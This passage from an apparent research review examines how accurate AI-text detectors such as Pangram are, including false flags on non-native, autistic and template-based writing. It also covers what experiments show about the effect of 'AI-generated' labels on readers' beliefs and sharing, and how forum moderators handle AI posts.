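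Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each word in a text. Models tend to pick likely words, so generated text has low perplexity, and many detectors of the time treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. People with a limited English vocabulary also tend to pick common words, so their writing can have low perplexity too. When the researchers had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, the detectors flagged only 12% of them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

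The samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the 61% figure for those seven detectors is a poor guide to the software that platforms use now.

### Non-native writers in newer tests

Recent work still reports high false positive rates. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a 2026 review of research relevant to medical students, gives a median rate of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experiments. But these medians depend on which detectors the experiments used, and false positive rates differ greatly between detectors.

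Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 freely available detectors on more than 100,000 manuscripts that non-native authors had sent to an editing company from 2018 to 2022. One detector flagged every manuscript, and another, Binoculars, flagged almost none. They used one fixed threshold for all 13, so the worst detectors might have done better with other settings. They also tested the same manuscripts after the company's human editors had corrected them. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the originals and 32% of the edited versions, while MAGE flagged 17% and 8%. Hiring an editor can therefore raise or lower a writer's risk of being wrongly flagged, depending on the detector. The researchers tested no commercial detectors, and one of them works for the editing company.

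The commercial companies' own figures show a much smaller gap. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on second-language English, compared with 0.01% overall. It gives its competitor Turnitin's rates as 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native speakers. According to GradPilot's comparison of detectors, Pangram tested its detector on the TOEFL essays in 2025 and flagged none. There were only 91 essays, so the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The essays had also been public for two years, so the detector may have been trained on them. *Scanning for Pangram errors* quotes a reader who raised the same objection to tests on prize-winning stories.

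*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also cites research in which carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native writers. This bias has probably shrunk a great deal in the best software, but there still seem to be no independent tests of Pangram on forum posts by non-native writers.

Formality may matter more than a writer's first language. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) set eight detectors to flag 5% of informal human writing. At that setting, the four strongest flagged between 71% and 98% of formal essays by native speakers. The false positive rate for Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, was 46.5% at the default threshold and zero after recalibration. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, found that detectors performed worst on dialect and informal English. The two results suggest that different detectors fail on different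 kinds of writing. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that errors on varied groups of writers are partly structural, so better engineering can't remove them all.

Non-native writers face a more serious problem when they use AI to polish their English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. After Google's Gemini reworked the same abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. A model did change the wording, and its instructions asked for more than grammar fixes, so these aren't strictly false positives, but the ideas and first drafts were the human authors' own. In 2023, a more polished vocabulary helped non-native writers avoid false flags, but getting that polish from a model now seems to make a flag more likely.

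### Autistic writers

Autistic people have reported being accused of using AI to write emails and coursework, and some blame their formal or formulaic style. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from communities for autistic people, compared with 1.5% of personal stories and requests for advice from general communities. The autistic communities' posts were shorter, and short posts attract more false flags, so they repeated the test on extracts of exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%.

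The difference is statistically significant but small, and it comes from a detector released in 2019. Chambers and Kelley also had to guess who was autistic from where people posted, and some of the newer posts may have contained AI text. Their study is a good reason to test current detectors on neurodivergent writers. It can't show that Pangram is biased against them, although Straight Arrow reports that a critic cited it against Substack's scans.

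### The Substack dispute

Substack's launch of Pangram scans in July 2026 angered two groups for different reasons. One group was writers who use AI and objected to readers finding out. Mack Collier told his newsletter's readers that he wouldn't apologise for using AI, because it improves the structure of his posts and helps him publish more. He might lose readers if his posts score high, but the score wouldn't be a false positive.

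Others write without AI but feared being wrongly labelled. 404 Media reports that the ghostwriter Alice Lemee called detectors "notoriously, wildly inaccurate". That description fits the old open-source detector that Jabarian and Imas tested, but not Pangram. Pangram's Max Spero told CJR that he has to overcome the memory of "a dozen AI detectors that sucked".

Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes about AI, argues in *Substack’s AI Detector and the Return of the Witch Hunt* that false flags fall on second-language and neurodivergent writers. His evidence includes the 61% figure from 2023, which came from detectors other than Substack's. He also writes that one detector flagged 97% of the non-native essays, but 97% was the share that at least one of the seven detectors flagged. Regardless of error rates, he objects to scoring writers because he thinks it starts from suspicion. He likes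 the "How I make this" statements because they start a conversation.

*Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?* quotes Tony Stubblebine, who runs the rival platform Medium. He thinks false flags hurt only honest writers, because dishonest ones will use a "humanizer", software that disguises AI writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* supports him, since Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites after one such tool had processed them. Pangram did much better against the humanizer tested in the Chicago audit, so some dishonest writers will escape detection, but probably fewer than Stubblebine suggests.

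Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, conceded that the tool is "not perfect" but argued that it benefits readers. Many readers welcomed the scans. A CNET journalist found the tool fairly accurate in a small test, according to the newsletter that quoted Stubblebine.

These accounts contain far more fears of false flags than actual cases. One commenter on that newsletter reported a 60% AI score for a post written without AI, but nobody else can check this. The best-documented case is in Freddie deBoer's *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. DeBoer, an essayist who says he never uses AI, learned that Pangram had rated a 300-word section of an old post 100% AI with high confidence. He bought a Pangram licence and submitted the whole post of about 5,000 words, which Pangram rated 100% human, also with high confidence. When he split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those human too.

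These verdicts contradict one another, so at least one must be wrong, whether or not one trusts deBoer's account. He also added 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 words he had published in 2017, and Pangram rated the whole passage 100% AI. That result labelled his own writing as AI, although the detector can locate a boundary only to within about 75 words and so might well miss where the added sentences began.

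### Templates and livestreams in China

Chinese platforms have to warn readers about content they suspect is AI-generated, even if the user has declared nothing. According to OCPL, many Rednote and Weibo users complain that the platforms flagged text they had written themselves using popular templates. Digital artists have the same problem with notices that their work "may contain AI", and many now draw on livestreams to prove otherwise, which OCPL calls a phenomenon. OCPL gives no counts for either group, so this shows that people are complaining but not how often the platforms are wrong.

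Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, argues that rigid tasks, editorial rules and platform templates push human writing towards the regularity that detectors use as a sign of machine writing. His experiment, on Russian text, varied the instructions given to models, so it doesn't measure how often people get flagged for using a template. It does show that formatting can change a verdict. In one case, removing only the emphasis marks from a text turned a confident "machine" verdict into "human".

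### What a false flag costs

Human writers whose work is wrongly labelled as AI may lose readers or income, much as AI users do after disclosing. The loss could be larger on platforms where software also controls distribution, such as LinkedIn and Rednote, because a mistake could hide a person's work. No platform appears to have published how many human posts it has demoted by mistake.

Lemee fears that a single false accusation of using AI could tarnish a writer's reputation "almost irreversibly", and Wong warns in *America Has a Pangram Problem*, an Atlantic article, that accusations could escalate into a witch hunt. On Substack, only the reader who requests a scan sees the result, but that reader can post a screenshot, as *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* points out. People may then take "100% AI" to mean that the software is certain, a mistake deBoer says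 is common.

The accused writer then has to prove that they didn't use AI. DeBoer argued that his essay was too strange for a chatbot to have written and had earned him almost nothing, but admitted that a writer who had used AI would have every reason to say the same. He could afford the licence and has no employer to worry about. He thinks a 22-year-old at the start of a career would find it much harder to respond.

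Some people change how they write to avoid suspicion. Tech Trenches describes writers who remove dashes and second-guess phrases they have used for a decade. This probably has little effect on a modern detector, which uses a huge number of signals, but it may satisfy a suspicious reader. OCPL suggests that false flags in China lead people to look for ways around detection. An honest writer could even run her own prose through a humanizer to avoid being accused of using AI, and the text she published would then be machine-altered.

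Readers can also make accusations without any software. Za’rou (2026) simulated people judging academic manuscripts by features they associate with AI. Among manuscripts by second-language writers, a rule based on frequent use of these features flagged 62%, and a rule requiring at least three of them together still flagged 38%. Real readers may be more careful than these simple rules, but removing a platform's detector won't stop them from guessing. An accurate detector could protect a writer from a reader's hunch, as deBoer's whole-essay result might have done if he had started with it.

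### How the risk grows with every post

If a detector's false positive rate is *f*, and each post is an independent chance of error, the probability of at least one false flag in *n* human-written posts is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

The table applies this to someone with 200 posts and to deBoer, who has published about 1,200 since ChatGPT's release.

| False positive rate | At least one false flag in 200 posts | At least one false flag in 1,200 posts |
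|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 70% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 11% |

If 1% of human-written pieces were wrongly flagged as AI, nearly every regular writer would eventually have to defend herself, but most never would at a rate of 0.01%. DeBoer, using a rate of 0.19%, expects two or three false flags in his own archive. At 0.01%, the expected number is about 0.12.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because a writer's style stays much the same from post to post. Epoch AI makes this point about its own test, which used five passages by each author. Suppose a detector wrongly flags half the posts by 2% of writers and none by anyone else. Its overall false positive rate is 1%, as in the table's first row. But after 200 posts each, those 2% have about 100 false flags apiece, and the other writers have none.

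False positive rates also vary with the type of writing. Pangram reports that its rate is 0.004% for academic essays and 0.49% for poetry. If errors within each type were independent, a writer with 200 pieces would have about a 0.8% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if they were all academic essays, and about a 63% chance if they were all poems.

Readers can further raise the risk of a false positive by running extracts through a detector. DeBoer worries that people will cut up essays that pass and search for a piece that fails. A 5,000-word essay contains about 17 separate 300-word sections, and each gives a hostile reader another chance to find one that the detector wrongly flags.

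### Remedies and their limits

Platforms should notify a writer when they label her post as AI or reduce its reach, because she can't contest a decision she doesn't know about. EU law already requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a post for breaking their rules. Scans that readers run privately are harder to deal with, since the writer may learn of one only when somebody posts the result.

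Draft history is the most useful evidence a wrongly accused writer can offer. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends considering drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation alongside any score. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* adds keystroke logs and recordings of the writing session. A platform with its own editor could save earlier drafts automatically, but many people write elsewhere and paste in the finished text, so missing drafts should never count as proof of guilt. A saved history isn't conclusive either, because a determined cheat can type out a chatbot's answer by hand. Requiring everyone to keep keystroke logs would be a lot of surveillance for a hobby forum.

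An appeal to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer has evidence beyond the text, because people are poor at recognising AI writing. DeBoer thinks accusers should first look broadly at someone's work instead of relying on a single scan. A moderator could start by running the detector on the writer's posts from before ChatGPT. If it flags those too, the writer's style is the likely cause.

Checking flagged text with a second detector may catch some mistakes. In a test by Visokay and colleagues, an open version of Pangram's model wrongly flagged 1,593 older web pages as AI-written, and Pangram 4 flagged none of them. But detectors that rely on the same clues can make the same mistake, as when all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

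Labels can also show uncertainty. GPTZero reports low, medium or high confidence, and Isley and colleagues found that ignoring those levels and counting "mixed" verdicts as AI raised its false positive rate about tenfold. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) presents a detector that gives no verdict on a short text when the evidence is weak. It also finds that a single threshold produces very different error rates for different kinds of text, and concludes that detectors need separate calibration for groups such as non-native writers. A forum would struggle to do this because it rarely knows a member's first language.

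A writer who checks a draft with an AI detector before publishing it can discover a false flag before anyone else does. She can then ask for a review or explain how she worked. But checking first may also tempt an honest writer to make her style blander to avoid being flagged.

### Appeals on the EA Forum and Substack

| | EA Forum | Substack |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the result | Every reader of the post | The reader who ran the scan, unless she shares it |
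| Check before publication | The label appears on a saved draft | The writer can scan a draft |
| How to object | Email the moderators, or report the post with an explanation | Report an error, remove the result or switch off scanning |
| Who decides | The moderators | The writer, if she removes the result or switches off scanning |

The EA Forum comes closer to offering a real appeal, because a person can consider the writer's explanation and correct a public label. But its policy doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or how long a decision should take. A writer may also have to persuade moderators who already trust Pangram's score.

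On Substack, a wrongly labelled writer can remove the scan result or switch off scanning without having to convince anybody. Neither step proves that she wrote the piece, because someone who published a chatbot's essay can do the same. Some writers also don't want to report errors. Smiley objects in *Why I won't be using Pangram AI scoring* that a report gives Pangram more of her writing, which she expects the company to use for training.

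Neither platform can control scans made elsewhere. DeBoer's disputed post was about a year old, and his accuser relied on a result from Pangram itself. According to AI Directory, Pangram's browser extension also labels posts on Substack, Reddit and other sites. Anyone who has installed it may therefore still see the wrong label on a writer's post after she wins her appeal on the platform.

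## What labels do to readers' beliefs

Even a correct "AI-generated" label may not help readers. In experiments on text, labels strongly affected who people thought the author was and often made the text seem slightly less accurate. They had no measurable effect on how persuasive the text was, and the evidence on whether they reduce sharing is mixed.

### Policy messages and a news article

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of persuasion. In July 2024 the researchers recruited 1,725 Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant read a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers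 told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. With the AI label, support rose 0.11 points more than with no label and 1.04 points less than with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI label and no label runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points, so even at the lower end, the AI label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' average effect.

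About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it. Among those who saw no label, 31% guessed that AI had written the message, 39% guessed that a person had, and the rest weren't sure. The label therefore changed many people's beliefs about the author without changing their views on the policy. Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share didn't differ significantly either.

Gallegos and colleagues chose issues on which few people have firm opinions, so the messages, and therefore the labels, had a good chance of making a difference. But the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which readers can weigh without much trust in the author. A label might matter more on a post about living with an illness, because TsviBT's argument about testimony applies most strongly to personal experience. Gallegos and colleagues also expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more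 personal.

In a British experiment, labeling an article as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a panel of 3,861 adults drawn at random from postal addresses, which represents the public better than a group of volunteers. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a one-sentence notice that ChatGPT had generated it.

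The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and people's interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for basic income and general concern about misinformation online barely changed.

Neither experiment found that labels made articles less persuasive. People can doubt an article slightly and keep the same opinion of a policy, because that opinion also depends on their politics and on the arguments themselves. The British result is weaker evidence because Wang and colleagues didn't measure support for the policy before people read the article. The article may have changed few minds even without a label, which would have left little persuasion for a label to reduce.

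The experiments' results on accuracy differ, and there are two plausible reasons. The American label credited an "expert" AI model, while the British one just named ChatGPT. The American study also had only about 530 people per label, so it was more likely to miss a small effect. Neither study tested the other's label, so these explanations are guesses.

The loss of perceived accuracy may shrink as people get used to AI. Half of the British participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI and its use in news. Among them, the label's effect works out at roughly 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 among the rest. When the experiment took place, in mid-2024, only 7% of people in the UK used ChatGPT weekly, according to a survey that Wang and colleagues cite.

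### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments on news headlines with almost 5,000 people in total. The first, in the United States, used eight true stories and eight false ones. For each story, participants saw either a headline written by a person or one written by ChatGPT. Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it made readers more sceptical without helping them tell which headlines were true.

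The AI label had a small effect, lowering accuracy ratings by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.56 points for a "False" label. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones, and the AI label roughly cancelled that advantage. Human headlines wrongly labeled as AI were rated 0.12 to 0.20 points lower, so a detector's mistake can make readers doubt accurate human writing.

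The next table shows how much an AI label changed the average rating in the text experiments, as a share of each scale's full range so that the results can be compared.

| Text and year of the experiment | Perceived accuracy | Support for the policy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy messages, 2024 | No significant change | +0.1%, not significant | No significant change |
| News article, 2024 | −4.1% | −0.6%, not significant | Not measured |
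| ChatGPT headlines, 2023 | −4.2% | Not measured | −2.4%, not significant |
| ChatGPT headlines, 2024 | −2.4% | Not measured | −2.0%, not significant |

Other experiments with text also had mixed results. Altay and Gilardi cite work by Toff and Simon in which a label made news articles seem less trustworthy but not less accurate. The drop in trust was much smaller when readers could see which sources the AI had used. Li and Yang found that labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or sharing.

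Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, in the United States and Britain, suggests that readers mark down labelled headlines because they assume AI did all the work. Some participants saw the label with no explanation. Others first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated": AI had polished a journalist's text, AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points when it was unexplained and by 0.08 points with the third definition. It had no significant effect with either of the other two.

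Readers therefore seem to assume that "AI-generated" means a model did all the work. This supports Neel Nanda's complaint that LessWrong's marked blocks make a carefully edited post look like slop. An author who used Claude to turn her own outline into an essay would probably get the same reaction as someone who typed a one-line request, unless the label distinguished the two. The EA Forum's three labels partly do so by describing how much of the text looks AI-written, but they don't show whether anyone checked it.

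### False claims with real photographs

Pictures raise a further problem, because a false claim can come with a genuine photograph. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half of the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image correctly labelled, and the last saw a third of the images mislabelled. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

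Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, as supporters of labels hope. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it had none. But people in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, most of which had no label. Belief in true claims with human-made images didn't change significantly.

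The researchers also measured how well people separated true claims from false ones. Let *H* be the share of true claims that a person accepts and *F* the share of false claims that she accepts. Her sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how cautious the participants were overall, this corresponds roughly to accepting 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. So labels left people slightly worse at the task that the labels were supposed to help with.

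Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used labels as a shortcut for deciding whether a claim was true, even though many didn't trust them. Two-thirds of the people who saw only correct labels thought some AI images were unlabelled.

Whether labels do more harm than good depends on the mix of true and false posts. Realistic AI images rarely illustrate true news stories, so the researchers had to rewrite captions to produce enough examples. But people routinely use models to write text about things that are true, and the headline experiments also found that labels reduced belief in true claims. On a forum where most AI-written posts are accurate, labels could therefore do more harm by casting doubt on true posts than good by protecting readers from false ones.

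### The implied authenticity effect

Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false stories carried fact-checking warnings, people were more likely to believe false stories without one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this happened even when the researchers had explained the labelling policy. The equivalent for AI labels is the implied authenticity effect, in which people trust unlabelled content more once some content carries a label. This effect could explain why participants believed more false claims with human-made photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also offer the explanation that labels drew people's attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception.

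*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) directly tested how labels affect belief, using 877 Instagram users in Germany. Participants saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six of them with AI images, and said whether each pictured event had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label. Labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) and raised belief in unlabelled images by about a fifth as much.

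A small increase in belief in unlabelled fakes matters if most fakes have no label. Suppose each label lowers belief in an AI fake by 0.27, and the presence of labels raises belief in every unlabelled fake by about 0.05. Labels then reduce total belief in AI fakes only if the platform labels more than about one in six of them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on a third of the deepfakes in their sample. At that rate, average belief in a fake would fall by about 0.05, a fifth of the fall if every fake were labelled.

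This calculation is only illustrative. Rare labels probably reassure people less, so the true break-even point could be lower. The calculation also leaves out human-made fakes, which become more believable, and genuine photographs, which people are right to trust more.

Nobody appears to have shown the implied authenticity effect for written posts. Altay and Gilardi looked for it in both of their experiments and found no significant change in ratings of unlabelled headlines, but they couldn't have detected an effect as small as the one for images. In their second experiment, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.11 points compared with no label. An effect a fifth of that size, as with images, would be about 0.02 points. They estimated that ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by 0.04 points, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11.

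Readers judge labelled text by comparing it with the text around it. In headline research by Longoni and colleagues, an AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when each participant saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 points when each saw both "AI" and "human" labels. Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles, described as written by either AI or a person. The AI description reduced trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of the two. These results make an implied authenticity effect plausible for text, but they measure trust in labelled items, not in posts without a label.

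The effect could grow as AI text spreads. A missing label can't do much to reassure readers who already assume that a person wrote any unlabeled post. But in the persuasion experiment, more than half of the people who saw no label suspected AI or weren't sure. Readers with such doubts have more reason to take a missing label as evidence that a person wrote the post, and they would be wrong whenever an author hadn't disclosed using AI or a detector had missed it.

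### Labels about origin and labels about harm

A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how someone made the content. A harm label warns that the content may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading.

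In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Of the differences between labels, only the one between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant. The second experiment tested a label saying that AI had generated the image and a label saying that the image could mislead people, separately and together. The combined label lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, although the two warnings didn't reinforce each other.

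The "AI-Generated" label, however, had no significant effect on people's willingness to share, like or comment on a post in either experiment. In the first experiment, the other three labels all reduced sharing and liking. People may share a picture because they find it funny or striking, even if they know AI made it.

Participants said the AI labels helped them understand how the image was made. They also said the labels helped at least somewhat in deciding whether the post was true, which the labels didn't address. The EU's Code of Practice stresses that an AI label is not a judgement about trust, but many readers treat it as one. That mistake did no harm in this experiment, because every post was misleading and more doubt was always the right response.

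Pawelczyk and colleagues found that "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels both reduced belief. Their "Misleading" label also stated that AI had made the image, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a harm warning.

For written posts, the nearest comparison is Altay and Gilardi's, in which the label "False" had about three times the effect of "AI-generated". But neither an author's declaration nor an AI detector can establish that a claim is false, so a platform that mainly wants to stop false claims needs fact-checking, whatever it does about AI. A disclosure rule can only produce labels about how a post was made, which suit readers who want to know whose words they are reading.

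Labels that suggest harm, such as "manipulated", would also be unfair to most authors who disclose AI use. Epstein and colleagues, whose work Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise, found that people correctly connected "AI generated" with AI content but took "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

### Labels that readers miss or can't interpret

A label can't affect a reader who doesn't notice it. Wittenberg and colleagues put their label in a small banner below the image, and some participants said they hadn't noticed it at first, even though they had only one post to look at. Readers of a busy feed would presumably miss more labels.

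Several members could hardly see the blocks that LessWrong first used to mark AI-written text. One reader described starting a passage, feeling that something was off, and only then realising that a model had written it. A reader who misses the start of a block attributes the model's words to the author, which is the error the rule is meant to prevent.

Some LessWrong readers notice the blocks but don't read them. One member mostly skips them and likes it when authors put them in collapsible sections. The label is useful to someone who wants human writing, whether or not they think the text is true. Belief experiments can't measure this use because they require everyone to read the text. The closest result is the small drop in interest that Wang and colleagues found.

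Vague labels may drive readers away without informing them. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested clear labels, ambiguous labels and no labels on 760 people in simulated scenes from the video platforms Bilibili and TikTok. People were more inclined to avoid content with an ambiguous label than content with a clear label or none. The researchers attribute this to the discomfort of conflicting information. If the result extends to text, China's notices about "suspected" AI content and the EA Forum's "Partly AI-written" label could also drive readers away while telling them little.

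More detail helps readers understand what was done to an image, but it doesn't necessarily make them believe the post. LeeYouk tested a system that lets creators record which parts of an image AI changed, and why. The 15 viewers in the study used these records to judge posts about a conflict involving the United States and Iran. Some approved of the disclosure but still didn't trust the image. This is sensible, since a creator can fully disclose how she made an image of something that never happened.

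### From surveys to a real feed

Survey participants know somebody is studying them, and asking them about accuracy prompts them to think about it. Someone scrolling through a feed may spend only a few seconds on each post and never ask whether it is true. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes two ways to get closer to ordinary behaviour. Researchers can build a mock feed, add labels to randomly chosen posts and record what people do. Or they can run the test on a live platform through its normal features, such as posts or advertisements. People behave naturally on a live platform, but researchers have little control over who sees what and find it hard to obtain proper consent.

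Engagement offers a rough check on the surveys, because both experiments and platform data exist for visual posts. Wittenberg and colleagues found no significant effect of an "AI-Generated" label on engagement, and neither did Gamage and colleagues, who tested ten label designs. But the Copenhagen experiments that Sørensen reports found a drop, which was substantial for fully AI-generated content. In TikTok data, Carney and colleagues also found lower engagement with posts that disclosed AI use.

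The studies aren't exactly comparable because they measured different things. In *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, the Copenhagen participants viewed Instagram profiles with labels showing how much AI had contributed to the content, which made the labels hard to overlook. The experiments without a clear effect asked people what they would do, and people aren't always good at predicting that. Surveys seem able to show that a label can change a reaction, but they are a poor way to predict how much it will change behaviour on a particular platform.

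For text, the closest field evidence comes from misinformation warnings. Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman found that warning labels on Twitter, now X, had no overall effect on how much people interacted with posts, though warnings that explained the problem or gave context could reduce interaction. An AI label usually gives less information than those warnings and doesn't mark the post as wrong, so it may well have almost no effect on sharing in a text feed.

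Changes in belief are harder to check because platforms record clicks, not opinions. Wittenberg and colleagues expect the effects they found to be smaller in real feeds, where labels are less noticeable. Earlier research on warnings suggests that people respond less after seeing many of them. None of the experiments on text followed readers for weeks, so they can't show whether an AI label still affects people's beliefs when they see it every day.

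The trial that Hunan University researchers registered on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, could answer several of these questions. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* describes five versions of an answer to each of 40 popular questions:

- a human answer with no label
- an AI answer with no label
- an AI answer labelled "AI-generated"
- an AI answer that a person has revised, with a label that says so
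- an AI answer with a label and references or data to support it

Comparing the unlabelled human and AI answers would show whether readers prefer human writing when they aren't told which is which. Comparing the labelled AI answer with the unlabelled one would isolate the effect of the label. The researchers planned to collect clicks, likes and comments from the platform and to ask the same users how credible they found the answers, so they could compare opinions with behaviour.

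The trial was due to run until the end of April 2026, but its registry entry, last updated in January, lists no results. It may also be too small to detect a label's effect. The researchers planned for 200 people per version and aimed to detect differences in credibility of at least 0.2 standard deviations, but the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by only 0.14 in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment. The answers come from new accounts with no followers, so the results would provide little evidence about writers whom readers already know.

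The EA Forum could test how its labels affect readers with data it already has. The labels change at fixed detector scores that readers never see. Posts just above and just below a boundary should be very similar apart from the label, so a difference in their votes or reading times would be a fair estimate of the label's effect. The main complication is that authors can see the label on a draft and may revise the post until it gets a better one.

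## What disclosure rules do to trust in a community

Forum members judge the labelled posts they read, but they also decide whether the forum is still worth their time. Experiments on single posts can't measure that second decision. The closest evidence comes from moderators, question-and-answer sites that banned AI text, and two art platforms.

### How to measure trust

Researchers could measure how many members keep posting, how much work moderators do, and how often members accuse one another of using AI. They could also ask members how much they trust the site.

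Any of these measures can mislead if used alone. Posting may rise because people paste in chatbot answers, or fall because they ask ChatGPT instead of one another. A heavier workload may come from more AI posts or just from a stricter rule. Accusations may become rarer because a community forbids them. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes such a rule in r/aiArt, a Reddit community for AI artwork, which bars members from questioning whether someone made an image with AI. A good study would record several measures before and after a disclosure rule began, and compare the changes with those in similar communities without one.

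### What Reddit's moderators saw

For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 volunteer moderators in the summer of 2023, who together ran more than 100 Reddit communities. Eleven thought that people who posted AI content were missing the point of the community, though that point varied. In r/changemyview, where people state an opinion and invite others to change it, a moderator objected that a generated post gives ChatGPT's view, and anyone who wants to argue with ChatGPT can do so elsewhere. Members of r/WritingPrompts come to practise writing, while r/AskHistorians depends on accurate answers.

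Eight moderators worried about distrust between members. One said that the mere possibility of AI text led people in a political community to accuse one another of using it. This moderator blamed that possibility, not a disclosure rule, so a community could have the same problem without one.

Moderators mostly relied on experience to identify AI posts. Twelve looked for giveaway wording or other patterns in the content, and six checked the account for signs such as a sudden change of style. Four used their knowledge of the subject. A moderator of r/museum, for instance, would be suspicious of a sixteenth-century French painter nobody had heard of. Six pasted posts into detectors, which were much weaker then than they are now. One detector flagged every poem an r/WritingPrompts moderator tried. On r/changemyview, moderators treated a detector's result as one check among several and tried to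 talk to the author.

This takes time that volunteer moderators may not have. When a network of bots posted generated text on r/AskHistorians, the moderators couldn't remove it fast enough. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said AI was far from the most common reason for removing a post, but called it the most threatening problem, partly because it was so hard to detect.

Some moderators said AI posts became rarer after they banned them. But they could count only the posts they recognised, and one suspected that many went unnoticed. Lloyd and colleagues recruited mainly from communities whose rules covered AI, so they heard little from communities where members don't mind AI.

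A rule seems most likely to influence people who mean well. Five moderators thought much of the AI posting came from a sincere wish to take part. One member had used ChatGPT only to meet r/changemyview's 500-character minimum. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive thought a rule might stop ordinary members who read it, but not bots. Lloyd and colleagues suggest showing the rule in the posting window, perhaps with a box to tick.

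### More rules, but mostly bans

The same researchers found AI rules in 20% of 800 very popular Reddit communities in 2023. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) later tracked 227,737 English-language communities from July 2023 to November 2024. The number with an AI rule rose from 1,348 to 2,808, still only 1.2% of the total. Among the largest 1% of communities, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. The earlier 20% came from a smaller and more popular group, so the lower percentages in the later study don't mean that rules became less common.

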